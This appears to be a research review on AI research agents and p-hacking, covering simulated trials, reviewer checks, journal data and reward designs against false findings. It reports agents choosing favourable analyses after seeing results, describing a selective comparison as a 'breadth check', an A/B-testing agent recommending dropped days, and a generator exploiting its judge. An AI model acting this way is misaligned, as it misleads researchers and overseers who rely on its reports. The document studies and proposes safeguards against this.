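| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |

Picking the best of the 18 available measurements would give a significant result at most about 60% of the time. Opus 5.5 could have reached its rate that way. The other three models must have searched further, for example by changing the control variables or the group of participants. Their false-positive rates are higher than the 67% that labs making the minimum effort reach in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

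GPT-6-Luna's code was fine. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the analyses it had chosen on fresh datasets with no effect, the results were significant only 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, as expected of valid tests. The false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's competence with methods from their integrity in using them, and GPT-6-Luna was competent enough to write a valid test almost every time.

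To measure the choosing directly, Gunsilius and colleagues exploited the fact that they could reset an agent and run it again:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis with its p-value.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run that same analysis on each. They separate the subsamples where it looks at least as significant as the original from those where it doesn't.
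3. They have fresh copies of the agent analyse the subsamples from scratch and count how often each group leads back to the original analysis.
4. They divide the agent's rate of choosing it in the favourable group by its overall rate. The result is the *selection multiplier*, and multiplying the reported p-value by it gives a corrected one.

An agent that ignored the results when choosing its analysis would have a multiplier of 1. In the simulated trial, GPT-6-Luna returned to its original analysis in 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. The median multiplier was about 19, which would turn a reported p-value of 0.01 into 0.19.

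More focused tasks left less room for this. When asked for the most statistically compelling finding in a famous dataset about minimum wages and fast-food jobs, GPT-6-Luna had a multiplier of 1.72, while Sonnet 5.5's was almost exactly 1. Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the smallest p-value, explaining that this would overstate the evidence after about 30 looks at the data. It often recognised the study, but its multiplier stayed near 1 when the researchers disguised the data. However, the same model reported false effects in 74% of the simulated trials, so its restraint on one task did not carry over to the other.

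Agents' own descriptions of what they did are not much help either. In a separate analysis of immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna compared six outcomes, chose the one with the clearest negative estimate, and described part of the comparison in its log as a "breadth check". Its multiplier was 2.42.

Miao and colleagues observed a similar process. Each of their agents fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. Agents with opposing opinions got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when they chose the final model. As with the AI Scientist, this selection stops when the project ends.

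The prompt asked for a compelling finding, so the rates in the table describe agents under mild pressure, and a neutral request might well give lower rates. But a reward for positive results also puts pressure on agents, probably more than the prompt did.

### Can reviewers tell?

Reviewers who see only the finished analysis usually find no serious error in it. Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer, built on a different company's model, check 160 analyses for serious errors, and 137 passed. People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then judged 40 of them, and a majority found no serious error in 31. Analyses from opposite camps passed at similar rates. In the minimum-wage study, the AI reviewer approved 98.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses.

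Each analysis was defensible by itself, so the reviewers were not necessarily careless. The problem, if there was one, was how each analysis related to the ones nobody reported. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue for testing the complete procedure, including the rule for choosing what to report, on data where the effect is absent. The simulated employment trial does this.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* reaches a similar conclusion about agents that carry out whole machine-learning projects. Its controlled experiments tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, for four faults: unsuitable benchmarks, leaks of test data into training, misleading measures of performance, and selecting the best result after the fact. Both systems showed some of these faults, with varying severity. The full logs and code revealed them much more effectively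 than the finished papers did. These experiments show that the systems make errors a reward could favour, but not what happens when a reward does favour them.

Miao and colleagues propose a correction that uses the agents' speed against the problem. Their *Agentic Bootstrap* has agents with different opinions try thousands of analyses of the same data, logs every one, and discards those with serious errors. A published result then gets an *m-value*:

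m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the published one) and (share at or above it)

An m-value describes how unusual a result is among the analyses that people could have run on the same data, whereas a p-value takes the analysis as fixed. For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed review, and 71% of them gave negative estimates. The middle 95% ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. The most extreme 5% of this distribution contained 13.5% of the analyses that human researchers had reported and 40% of their significant results.

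The reference set cost about $100, so the check is practical. But a small m-value shows only that a result is unusual, and unusual analyses are sometimes the best ones. A large m-value also doesn't guarantee that the result was selected honestly. For example, when GPT-6-Luna chose the clearest of six outcomes, about 12% of the other analyses were at least as extreme, so the m-value was an unremarkable 0.23.

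Training on positive results would probably make this weakness worse. The reference set includes analyses that agents tried but didn't report, so comparing a reported result with the set can show that an agent chose an extreme one. If training changed which analyses agents try, the reference set would shift in the same direction, and the biased results would look typical.

The replay method doesn't need a reference set because it compares an agent only with itself. Applied to the simulated trial, it reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. However, it needs up to 640 extra runs for each reported analysis. It also misses more real effects, detecting a true effect of the programme only about half the time when a test fixed in advance would detect it 79% of the time. The method fails when the agent almost never makes the same choice twice, which was the case for 19 of the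 99 analyses.

### P-hacking in live product tests

Agents have also recommended p-hacking in real-world use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta staff interpret A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. The agent chooses which procedures to run, and fixed code computes every number in its reports.

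This design protects the numbers, but the agent can still suggest which ones to use. Daley and colleagues found "a number of sessions" in which it recommended p-hacking, for example by dropping days with unfavourable readings. They don't report how often this happened. Some of the staff had also searched for a favourable time window themselves. In a four-week test of a change that does nothing, the chance that at least one of the four weeks looks significant is about 19%. Searching all the overlapping seven-day periods raises that chance further.

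Daley and colleagues think agents strengthen the old temptation to run extra comparisons, because each one now takes seconds instead of an analyst's time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) similarly argues that preregistration offers little protection when research uses language models as instruments, because anyone can run an existing model, look at the output and revise the plan immediately.

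Meta's case is the closest of these to the conditions of the lab model, because people with a stake in positive results chose which analyses to use. The company now audits completed sessions for signs of searching, such as exclusions that somebody added after seeing the results. Daley and colleagues don't report whether the agent's habits changed over time, and nothing in their account suggests that the sessions were used as training data.

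### How the findings connect to the lab model

In the 2016 model, careless methods spread because some labs already use them, they produce more publishable results, and journals can't tell those results from sound ones. All three conditions now hold for AI agents in at least some settings. Agents can also repeat an analysis for almost nothing. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 statistical models in about 15 minutes for $1.68.

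The simulated employment trials give an estimate of how large the advantage would be. Suppose that one programme in ten has a real effect, of a size that a test fixed in advance detects 79% of the time. An agent that always ran that test would get a positive result in about 12% of its studies (0.1 × 0.79 + 0.9 × 0.05). GPT-6-Luna reported a positive result in every dataset with a real effect of this size and in 98% of those without one, so it would get one in about 98% of its studies, or 7.9 times as many. In the lab model, a lab with minimum effort publishes 8.7 times as much as a careful one, or 5.4 times if speed makes no difference.

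Under the replicator equation, a habit with that advantage would grow from 1% of projects to 39% after two rounds and 83% after three. About nine in ten of its positive results would be false. The equation assumes that the habit keeps its advantage and that nothing else in the training opposes it, so these figures are a poor guide to any real training schedule. They do show that a reward for positive results would strongly favour the behaviour GPT-6-Luna already displays.

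The strongest reason to doubt the prediction is that other parts of the models' training may well work against it. Agents refuse blunt requests to p-hack, and the newest models ignore assigned opinions that swayed Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5.5 volunteered that it had looked at the data too many times to trust its smallest p-value. Developers presumably trained much of this behaviour into the models, deliberately or not. Later training on outcomes might or might not erode it. Tests of finished models can't settle this, because it depends on what happens during that training.

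### The missing experiment

A direct test would train an agent over several rounds, rewarding it for positive results or publication, and track its false discovery rate. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no such experiment, but one may have appeared elsewhere or under another description.

Several studies come close to testing whether rewarding AI idea generators for outcomes leads to more false findings. Yang and Shi saw the share of true hypotheses fall, but they rewarded hypotheses for how promising they were judged to be, not for their outcomes. Lin and colleagues trained on predicted outcomes, but in engineering, where it is hard to pass off false claims as true. No project has tested the ideas of the generators trained on predicted citations. Gunsilius and colleagues measured false findings carefully but did not change the models.

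A good test would have to track more than the false discovery rate, because two different changes can raise it. If an agent matches the careful labs in the 2016 model, 36% of its positive results are false. Doubling its false-positive rate raises this to 53%, and would mean that the agent had become careless, as the 2016 model predicts. Halving the base rate, the share of tested ideas that are true, raises it to 54%, and would mean that the agent had started testing bolder ideas with the same care. A second copy of the agent, trained for as long on random rewards, would show how much of any decline came from the extra training and how much from the reward.

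Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Detecting a rise in the false discovery rate from 36% to 50% would take about 190 positive results from each version of the agent, or roughly 1,500 studies at the starting rate of positive results. Each measurement would cost about $2,600 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid. Training on 4,000 research tasks with eight attempts at each, the scale Tong and colleagues used for their idea generator, would add about $54,000 in agent runs, plus the computing needed to update the model. Many university groups could afford a smaller version.

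## Is AI already changing what gets published?

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at least one leading journal has received many more submissions, and abstracts in medicine and social science have become less likely to report that something had no effect. Selection for positive results would produce both changes, but so would other causes, and neither change shows that journals now publish more false findings. The evidence comes almost entirely from human authors who use AI while universities and journals reward them as before, so it is weak evidence about AI systems trained on outcomes.

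### What would selection for positive results look like in journals?

In the 2016 lab model, journals print only positive results, so the literature looks equally successful however careless the labs become. Real journals print some negative results, so carelessness should raise their share of positive papers, though other changes would raise it too. The table uses the model's formulas with a power of 0.8 and assumes that journals print one in 20 negative results at the start.

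| What changes | Positive papers, as a share of all papers | False findings, as a share of positive papers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (careful labs, one hypothesis in ten true) | 74% | 36% |
| Labs become careless, and the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 20% | 88% | 69% |
| Only one negative result in 50 reaches print | 88% | 36% |
| Labs choose better hypotheses, 28% of them true | 88% | 14% |

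A rising share of positive results could therefore mean that the literature is getting much worse or much better. Only checking the findings themselves, for example by replication, could show which.

### Fewer null claims after ChatGPT

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Chicago, is the largest analysis so far. It covers about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. A classifier checked every sentence of each abstract for null claims, meaning statements that there is no effect, difference or relationship. Over that period, 74% of the medical papers and 77% of the social science papers had no null claim in the abstract.

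That share had been falling, plausibly because of preregistration and the other reforms that followed the replication crisis. After ChatGPT's release it rose sharply in both fields, and more in medicine, where researchers use AI more. Bao and colleagues write that this rise undid a decade of progress. They also found that the typical topic in both fields moved away from its 2010 position faster after the release. In medicine, they found that the range of topics first widened and then shrank.

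Bao and colleagues compared all papers from before the release with all papers from after it, so they can't show that AI caused the rise. They didn't compare papers whose authors used a chatbot with papers whose authors didn't. Anything else that changed at about the same time, such as the end of the surge in pandemic research, could have contributed. The rise was larger in medicine, which fits the AI explanation, but that comparison covers only two fields. Their measure of AI use also counts papers that have AI as a method or topic, and medicine was ahead on that measure before chatbots existed.

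The timing suggests that writing changed before research did. Most papers that appeared in 2023 report studies designed and started before ChatGPT was available, so AI-generated hypotheses can hardly explain a sharp rise so soon, but chatbots that helped write abstracts could. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study in which language models' summaries of research overgeneralised the findings in 26–73% of cases and were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to do so. If authors let a chatbot condense their results, a null finding could disappear from the abstract but remain in the paper.

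The classifier is another source of doubt. Bao and colleagues trained it on 2,000 example hypotheses written by a language model, and its 99.5% accuracy applies to examples like those, not to sentences from real abstracts. It relies on typical wording such as "no effect", so if chatbots prefer phrases like "comparable outcomes", it could miss null claims it used to catch. Although the rise is good evidence that abstracts changed, it is weak evidence of a change in research. In psychology, at least, published results were still getting statistically stronger in 2024.

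### What one journal's editors saw

Journal editors can study rejected papers that readers never see. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), an editorial by the AI task force of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, analysed 6,957 first submissions to the journal from January 2021 to February 2026. The task force scored the abstracts with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote.

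Submissions in 2024 and 2025 were 42% higher than in the two years before. The editorial calls the earlier period "before ChatGPT", although it includes ChatGPT's first year, so the true increase could be somewhat larger. The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell, so papers with more AI writing account for the whole increase.

The next table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. In a desk rejection, an editor rejects a paper without sending it to reviewers. An invitation to revise is the usual step before acceptance.

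| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk rejections | Invitations to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 70% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI made no clear difference to editors' decisions, but editors rejected heavily AI-written papers far more often. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors mostly judged these papers weak without recognising the AI writing. When the task force compared submissions by the same authors, the amount of AI writing no longer had a significant effect on decisions. AI may therefore not have made the papers weak, and perhaps authors with weaker papers rely on it more.

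The filter seems to be working, since nearly all the papers the journal has published so far have low AI scores. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative AI makes it easy to look convincing, which should make weak papers harder to spot. At this journal, the AI-written abstracts were harder to read than the others, so heavy AI users may not have gained much from its polish.

But the filter depends on volunteers, and the journal had to go from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. More than 30% of recent reviews also show some AI writing, and these reviews focus more on theory and less on data, even after the task force accounted for differences between reviewers and between papers. So far, the task force has found little evidence that AI-written reviews affect which papers the editors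 reject.

Rejection may not discourage heavy AI use, because AI also saves authors time. A heavily AI-written paper was about a quarter as likely to get an invitation to revise as one with little AI writing. An author who could write four heavily AI-written papers in the time that one ordinary paper takes would still expect slightly more invitations. The 2016 model doesn't allow such a large gain in speed, but the editorial says a paper can now take days to write instead of weeks or months.

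The task force also tested whether career incentives contribute to the increase. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how much they published in 24 leading journals, including *Organization Science*. Some schools responded by publishing much more in those journals. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of them with 48 schools that had a similar record before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions from the responsive schools grew by about 0.1 more per school per month than submissions from the matched schools. Essentially all of the extra growth was in papers with AI scores above 15%.

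A fast way of producing papers spread more where publication counts seem to matter more, which is the closest the real data come to the mechanism that Smaldino and McElreath described. The effect is small, roughly one extra submission per school per year. It shrinks by a third when the task force leaves out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the growth in the most heavily AI-written papers is then no longer significant. Schools rarely disclose their incentives, so the task force had to infer them from old publication patterns. The editors admit in Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* that the analysis isn't perfect.

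None of these figures measures false findings. Pangram detects AI writing, so if an agent p-hacked an analysis and a person wrote the paper, Pangram would give the paper a low score.

### Do language models avoid null hypotheses?

Authors decide what to submit, but the models they use have their own tendencies. Bao and colleagues tested these tendencies with 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted each paper's research puzzle, background and hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses based only on the puzzle and background.

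All 26 models proposed null hypotheses less often than the human authors, who rarely proposed them either. Searching the web didn't help. Bao and colleagues see this as a new version of the file drawer problem, in which researchers never start studies that might find nothing, rather than running them and leaving the results unpublished.

The comparison is imperfect because the models had instructions to write "publishable" and novel hypotheses. Journals tend to avoid null results, so a model that left them out was arguably following instructions. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors already knew their results. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The test still shows that a model can favour positive claims without any training on outcomes.

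The researchers then asked the papers' authors to judge the ideas. Of 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of those supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each set covered an idea's novelty, feasibility, and probability of being true, and the scientist's willingness to pursue it. Willingness depended most on whether the idea seemed likely to be true, rising by 0.31 points for each extra point for probability, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own.

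These ratings could become a reward. Ratings by existing AI judges correlated only weakly with the scientists' (at most 0.35), so Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings. In 67% of pairs of biology ideas, it picked the one that a scientist had rated more likely to be true. For comparison, two human reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The model would reward ideas for seeming promising to scientists, not for their outcomes. A generator trained on its score for how likely an idea is to be true would learn to propose what experts already believe, much like one rewarded for positive results under sound tests.

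### A literature with its failures missing

Chauhan's paper, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, offers an explanation for the models' bias. Language models learn from published research, and AI research agents search it for evidence, but most failed studies never reach it. Chauhan measures the distortion with the *null result gap*:

null result gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

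For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at 92% and the second at 36%, the replication rate in a project that repeated 100 studies. That gives a gap of 0.56. The estimated gap is about 0.60 in drug discovery and 0.35 in cancer biology.

Chauhan calls these order-of-magnitude estimates, and they depend heavily on which project's replication rate is used. The SCORE project's figures (90% of outcomes significant, 49% of papers replicated) would give a gap of about 0.41. The actual gap may be smaller, because some true findings fail to replicate.

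An AI system can inherit the gap without making any mistake of its own. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. A system that found only the early, mostly successful studies might propose new treatments based on them, although a large multi-lab replication found little support for the effect. Missing warnings cause similar trouble. Chauhan cites a test in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns, and none of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns.

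Chauhan also argues that AI systems amplify the gap when they search for evidence, write it up and judge the result. Multiplying factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 for these steps gives a total amplification of 2.18, but the factors are educated guesses based on studies of related biases, and nobody has measured them in a working system. With a factor of 1.1 for each step, the total would be 1.33.

This inheritance requires no reward, so it would affect both the chatbots that human authors use and generators trained on outcomes. Training on citations could add to it. Both groups that trained generators on predicted citations built their predictors from posted or published papers, so the training data left out failed ideas that were never released.

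### What happens when AI also suppresses null results

Bao and colleagues built a simulation to explore what these tendencies might do to a whole field. The field tries to estimate the sizes of 20,000 effects, most of them small. Each study reports the true effect plus some error, part of which other studies of the same question share. The field's error on a question is

error = (shared bias)² + ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

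where n is the number of studies and ρ is the share of the random error that they have in common. (The random error has a variance of 1.) Net knowledge is 1 minus the average error. More studies reduce only the last term, so when ρ is 0.2, even a million studies of one question are worth only five independent ones.

Suppressing null results adds to the shared bias. The simulation treats any study that estimates an effect below zero as a null result and removes most of these. If the true effect is zero, removing 98% of them raises the published average by 0.77 standard deviations of a single study's error. If the true effect is two standard deviations, the average rises by only 0.05. Running more studies doesn't remove this bias, because the same kind of result goes missing each time.

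The next table compares a field without AI to a fully automated one. The no-AI figures for net knowledge come from the simulation's equations, assuming that human researchers share no blind spot.

| | No AI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per question (n) | 3 | 30 |
| Share of random error in common (ρ) | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Shared blind spot | 0 | 0.10 |
| Null results suppressed | 90% | 98% |
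| Net knowledge | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Net knowledge if nobody suppressed null results | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Bao and colleagues emphasise that net knowledge drops from 0.76 to 0.47 under full automation. Most of the drop comes from suppressing null results at the rate they assume for humans, which alone lowers net knowledge to 0.53. Extra suppression by AI accounts for the remaining 0.06. Full automation does slightly worse than no AI when researchers suppress null results, and clearly better when they don't. In the simulation, the best share of work to give AI is lower in fields that already have many studies.

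The suppression rates are the weakest part of the simulation by Bao and colleagues. They say they based the 98% rate on their findings, but their survey measured which hypotheses models propose, not which results researchers or AI systems withhold. They present the simulation as an "existence proof", which shows that such harm is possible but not how likely it is. They also set the amount of AI and its suppression rate by hand, so the simulation includes no selection. An agent trained on positive results might suppress more null results as training went on.

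## Which changes to the reward protect sound methods?

Universities are slow to change how they hire, so Smaldino and colleagues asked in 2019 whether funders and journals could protect careful labs while hiring committees kept judging candidates by how many papers they had published. Their simulations suggest that this can work if funders reward careful methods directly. Developers of AI systems can change a reward much faster, but they also need a way to tell careful work from careless work. Every reform below depends on who checks the work and how well.

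### Grants for careful labs

In the 2019 model, a lab's rigour is simply its false-positive rate, which starts at 5% and changes slightly whenever a new lab inherits it. Careless work is no faster than careful work, but every study costs one unit of funding. A new lab has ten units and must win a grant to get more. In each step, ten random labs apply for one grant, and Smaldino and colleagues compared three rules for awarding it:

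- publication record, where the applicant with the most papers wins
- methodological integrity, where the applicant with the lowest false-positive rate wins
- a lottery among the ten

The lottery slowed the decline in methods, but the field ended up as badly off as under the publication rule. Careless labs lost their advantage in winning grants, but they still published more, so more new labs inherited their methods.

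Funding the most careful applicant worked very well when grants were small. It worked less well with grants of up to 85 units, because labs last 100 steps on average and run at most one study per step, so one early grant could pay for most of a lab's career. Labs with such a grant could then compete on publications alone, and methods eventually got worse even though funders had backed only the most careful applicants. The rule also reduced the total number of papers, since careful labs get fewer positive results.

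No real funder knows a lab's false-positive rate, so Smaldino and colleagues treated this rule as a best case and also tested weaker versions. In a mixed rule, the most careful applicant wins some of the grants and a lottery decides the rest. When grants were small, reserving even a small share of them for the most careful applicants kept false discoveries low, and the researchers suggest 20% as an example. A modified lottery excludes applicants whose false-positive rate is above a threshold and draws at random among the others. Even a lenient threshold, which excluded only labs with a false-positive rate of 30% or more, cut the false discovery rate by 60% in many of the settings they tried, compared with a pure lottery or funding by publication record.

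That reduction probably needs help from journals. If selection pushes every lab up to the 30% limit and journals print only positive results, the model implies that 77% of published findings would be false, compared with 92% if labs accepted every false hypothesis. If journals also printed 40% of negative results and reviewers caught 40% of wrong ones, the corresponding figures would be 33% and 87%, a reduction of about 60%.

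### Cleaner journals, careless labs

The model includes two reforms that journals could make without any funder. They can publish a larger share of negative results (p), and their reviewers can catch and block a larger share of wrong results (r). A wrong result is either a false positive or a negative result for a true hypothesis. The number of papers a lab gets from each study is then

papers = bW + (1 − b)α(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − α)p + b(1 − W)p(1 − r)

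A lab that becomes more careless turns some correct negative results into false positives. A correct negative result is published with probability p, and a false positive with probability 1 − r. Carelessness therefore increases the lab's expected number of publications as long as p + r is less than 1. The table compares a lab with a false-positive rate of 5% with one that accepts every false hypothesis, using the model's power of 0.8 and base rate of 0.1.

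| Negative results published | Wrong results caught | Papers per 100 studies, careful lab | Papers per 100 studies, careless lab | Share of the careless lab's papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12.5 | 98 | 92% |
| 50% | 0% | 56 | 99 | 92% |
| 0% | 50% | 10 | 53 | 85% |
| 0% | 99% | 8.0 | 8.9 | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 53.5 | 53.5 | 85% |
| 70% | 70% | 70 | 35 | 77% |

This agrees with the simulations, in which either reform alone had to be nearly perfect to work. Together, the two worked at lower, though still high, levels. Over most of the range, the labs' own false-positive rates stayed high.

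The row with 99% shows why Smaldino and colleagues distinguish a cleaner literature from better methods. Only a tenth of the careless lab's papers are wrong, so the journals look healthy. But the lab still accepts every false hypothesis and publishes 11% more than its careful rival, so its methods spread. They write that this kind of review holds back bad science but not "bad *scientists*". If the reviewers' standards lapsed, 92% of published findings could be false almost at once, because no lab would have kept careful methods. Smaldino and colleagues also doubt that reviewers who did shoddy work could review so well.

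A developer could make the same mistake with an AI research agent by filtering out its bad papers before release while still rewarding it for positive results. The released papers would improve, but training would keep making the agent's methods worse.

### Random audits

Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs*, tested a way to reward rigour that needs no grants. At regular intervals in their version of the 2016 model, auditors pick a random lab with at least 50 papers and no previous audit. They examine its whole record and close it if its false-positive rate is in the worst third of the field. If the lab survives, it raises its effort by 5 points out of 100. Its parent and child labs do the same, on the assumption that their members worry about being audited next.

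The table shows the share of 500 runs in which the field did not collapse to minimum effort. The last five rows each keep the schedule that audits 1.35% of papers and change one other setting.

| Audit design | Runs that avoided the collapse |
|---|---|
| No audits | 0.2% |
| 1.35% of papers audited | 71% |
| 1.94% of papers audited | 95% |
| Auditors close no labs | 90% |
| Effort rises by 1 point instead of 5 | 100% |
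| Effort rises by 10 points | 9% |
| Auditors close labs, but no lab raises its effort | 0.4% |
| Labs start at an effort of 50 instead of 75 | 0% |

Closing bad labs did almost nothing, and the benefit came from the labs that improved. Small improvements worked best because effort reduces output. By the 2016 formulas, a lab that goes from an effort of 75 to 76 publishes 0.6% fewer papers, but one that goes to 85 publishes nearly 6% fewer and loses out to labs that nobody has audited. Relatives mattered a great deal. Audits succeeded in 43% of runs when only the relatives improved and in 5% when only the audited lab did. (The text of the paper describes this the other way round, but these are the figures in its results table.)

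The bottom row of the table is discouraging because audits at this rate never saved a field with an effort of 50, even though its false-positive rate is about 7%, hardly worse than the conventional 5%. Barnett and colleagues accept that real fields may already be in that position and would then need many more audits.

They estimate that auditing 1.94% of papers would add $169 to the cost of every published paper, or $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. This appears to be ten times too high on their own assumptions. It implies about $8,700 per audited paper, which is one auditor's salary for a month, but they assume an auditor would cover ten papers in that time. Either figure is small compared with the cost of the research.

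The main simulations assume that auditors know each lab's false-positive rate. Random errors of about 20% did no harm, because each audit covers at least 50 papers. In a more realistic version, auditors saw only visible mistakes, which appeared in a quarter of the papers with false findings. Auditing still reduced false positives from 30 to 12 per 100 papers. Labs' own assurances would be a poor substitute for audits. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* points out that any lab can claim to use randomisation and blinding, so such claims are useful only if others can verify them.

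### Training an agent to replicate research

In the 2016 model, labs were rewarded as much for careless replications as for careful ones, which is one reason replication failed to protect sound methods. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026) instead trained an AI research agent with a reward that depends on how well it carries out a replication.

They took 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science and removed results figures one at a time, which gave 310 tasks. The agent, called Faraday, receives a paper without one of its figures. It then has an hour and part of one graphics processor to rerun the experiment, scaled down if necessary, and draw the figure. A language model writes a marking scheme for each task, and Faraday never sees it. A judge built on GPT-5.5 then reads the code and the record of the work, reruns parts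 of it if it needs to, and compares the result with the original figure. It gives five marks between 0 and 1:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it worked honestly and followed its instructions

The reward is the average of the five marks over three separate judgements.

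Faraday, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters, directs a much larger coding agent. It outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of tasks like those in its training and on 60% of tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on. An automatic procedure that rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times did not close the gap. In one task, the agents had to train a small network to produce regular pulses, and their early attempts failed. Faraday's coding agent then tried to build the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. GPT-5.5 steered its network towards the expected answer and then picked a favourable version to show. Falck and colleagues chose this example because Faraday's lead was unusually large. Faraday only matched Claude's score for honesty.

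How well the scores reflect rigour depends on the judge. When PhD-level researchers ranked the same attempts, the judge agreed with them on about 60% of pairs, and they agreed with one another on about 65% (percentages derived from the reported rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.30). These comparisons used only tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement may be higher on other tasks. The judge also runs on the same model that writes much of Faraday's code in the tests, so it may miss the same problems that model misses.

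More seriously, two of the five marks reward agreement with the published result. Suppose Faraday repeats an experiment flawlessly and finds that the paper was wrong. If the judge gives it nothing for those two marks, Faraday scores 0.6. An agent that reproduces the figure and the claim scores higher if it averages more than a third on the other three marks. This probably does little harm with famous papers, and Falck and colleagues report that Faraday sometimes failed to replicate results they were confident in. But in a literature where half of the findings are false, the same reward would favour confirming the false ones too.

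They also suggest that judging the whole record afterwards makes reward hacking harder, because the agent has no fixed target to aim at. That may be true of crude tricks, but the agent trains against the judge for hundreds of steps, and *Debate as Reward* reports that its generator exploited one version of the judge after another.

### Training on tests with known answers

Simulated data let researchers measure rigour without a judge's opinion, because whoever simulates the data knows which test is appropriate. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 8,642 statistical tasks with simulated data. The answer to each task is the p-value from the appropriate test. In some tasks the data contain no effect, and in others the effect is borderline or moderate.

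Their agent first learned from 3,851 worked examples by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then trained on rewards. It has to choose a test, run it and report a p-value and a conclusion. The reward is

0.9 × exp(−|z<sub>reported</sub> − z<sub>correct</sub>|) + 0.1 if the conclusion is right

Here z is the p-value converted to a number of standard errors from zero, capped at 5. An answer without working code earns nothing. The table compares this rule with a reward of 1 for any p-value below 0.05.

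| Correct p-value | Reported p-value | Fisher-R1's reward | Reward for positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0 |

An agent earns the same reward for a correct null result as for a correct positive one, so it gains nothing by favouring either. When there is no effect, the right test still gives a p-value below 0.05 in about 5% of datasets, and the agent earns the full reward for reporting that result. This is sensible because the reward then depends on the method rather than luck.

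Miao, Mu and colleagues tested the agent on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks with real data from economics, biology and medicine. Statisticians checked the answers, which come from rerunning the original analyses. On the harder tasks, the 7-billion-parameter version of Fisher-R1 reached the right conclusion 63% of the time, up from 38% before training. A 14-billion-parameter version reached 66%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58%, though GPT-5.4 did better on the easier tasks (93% against 87%). In one example, a few extreme data points created an apparent link between the number of mutations in a tumour and its purity. GPT-5.4 detected the extreme points but used a method that they distort, and reported a false discovery. Fisher-R1 used a rank-based test and found no link.

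Most of the improvement seems to be in competence. The researchers examined one attempt at each task and found that the share that failed for operational reasons had fallen from 44% to 8.5%, and the share with a badly chosen method from 12% to 7%. Even the 14-billion-parameter version got close to the reference p-value on only a third of the harder tasks. Each task has a single hypothesis, and the benchmark does not cover corrections for multiple comparisons, so neither the training nor the test covers what went wrong in the simulated employment trials, where agents that could write valid tests searched through many analyses and reported a favourable one.

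The agent has no influence over the answers, so it can't easily game them. But a language model wrote the simulations, so the agent was trained on any mistakes that model made about which test was appropriate. A reward based on one reference analysis also discourages other defensible analyses.

### Committing before the test exists

Preregistration offers little protection when a language model produces the data, because a researcher can try the model beforehand. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah therefore propose that researchers preregister the full procedure and a list of eligible future models, then run the study on the first of those models that a company releases.

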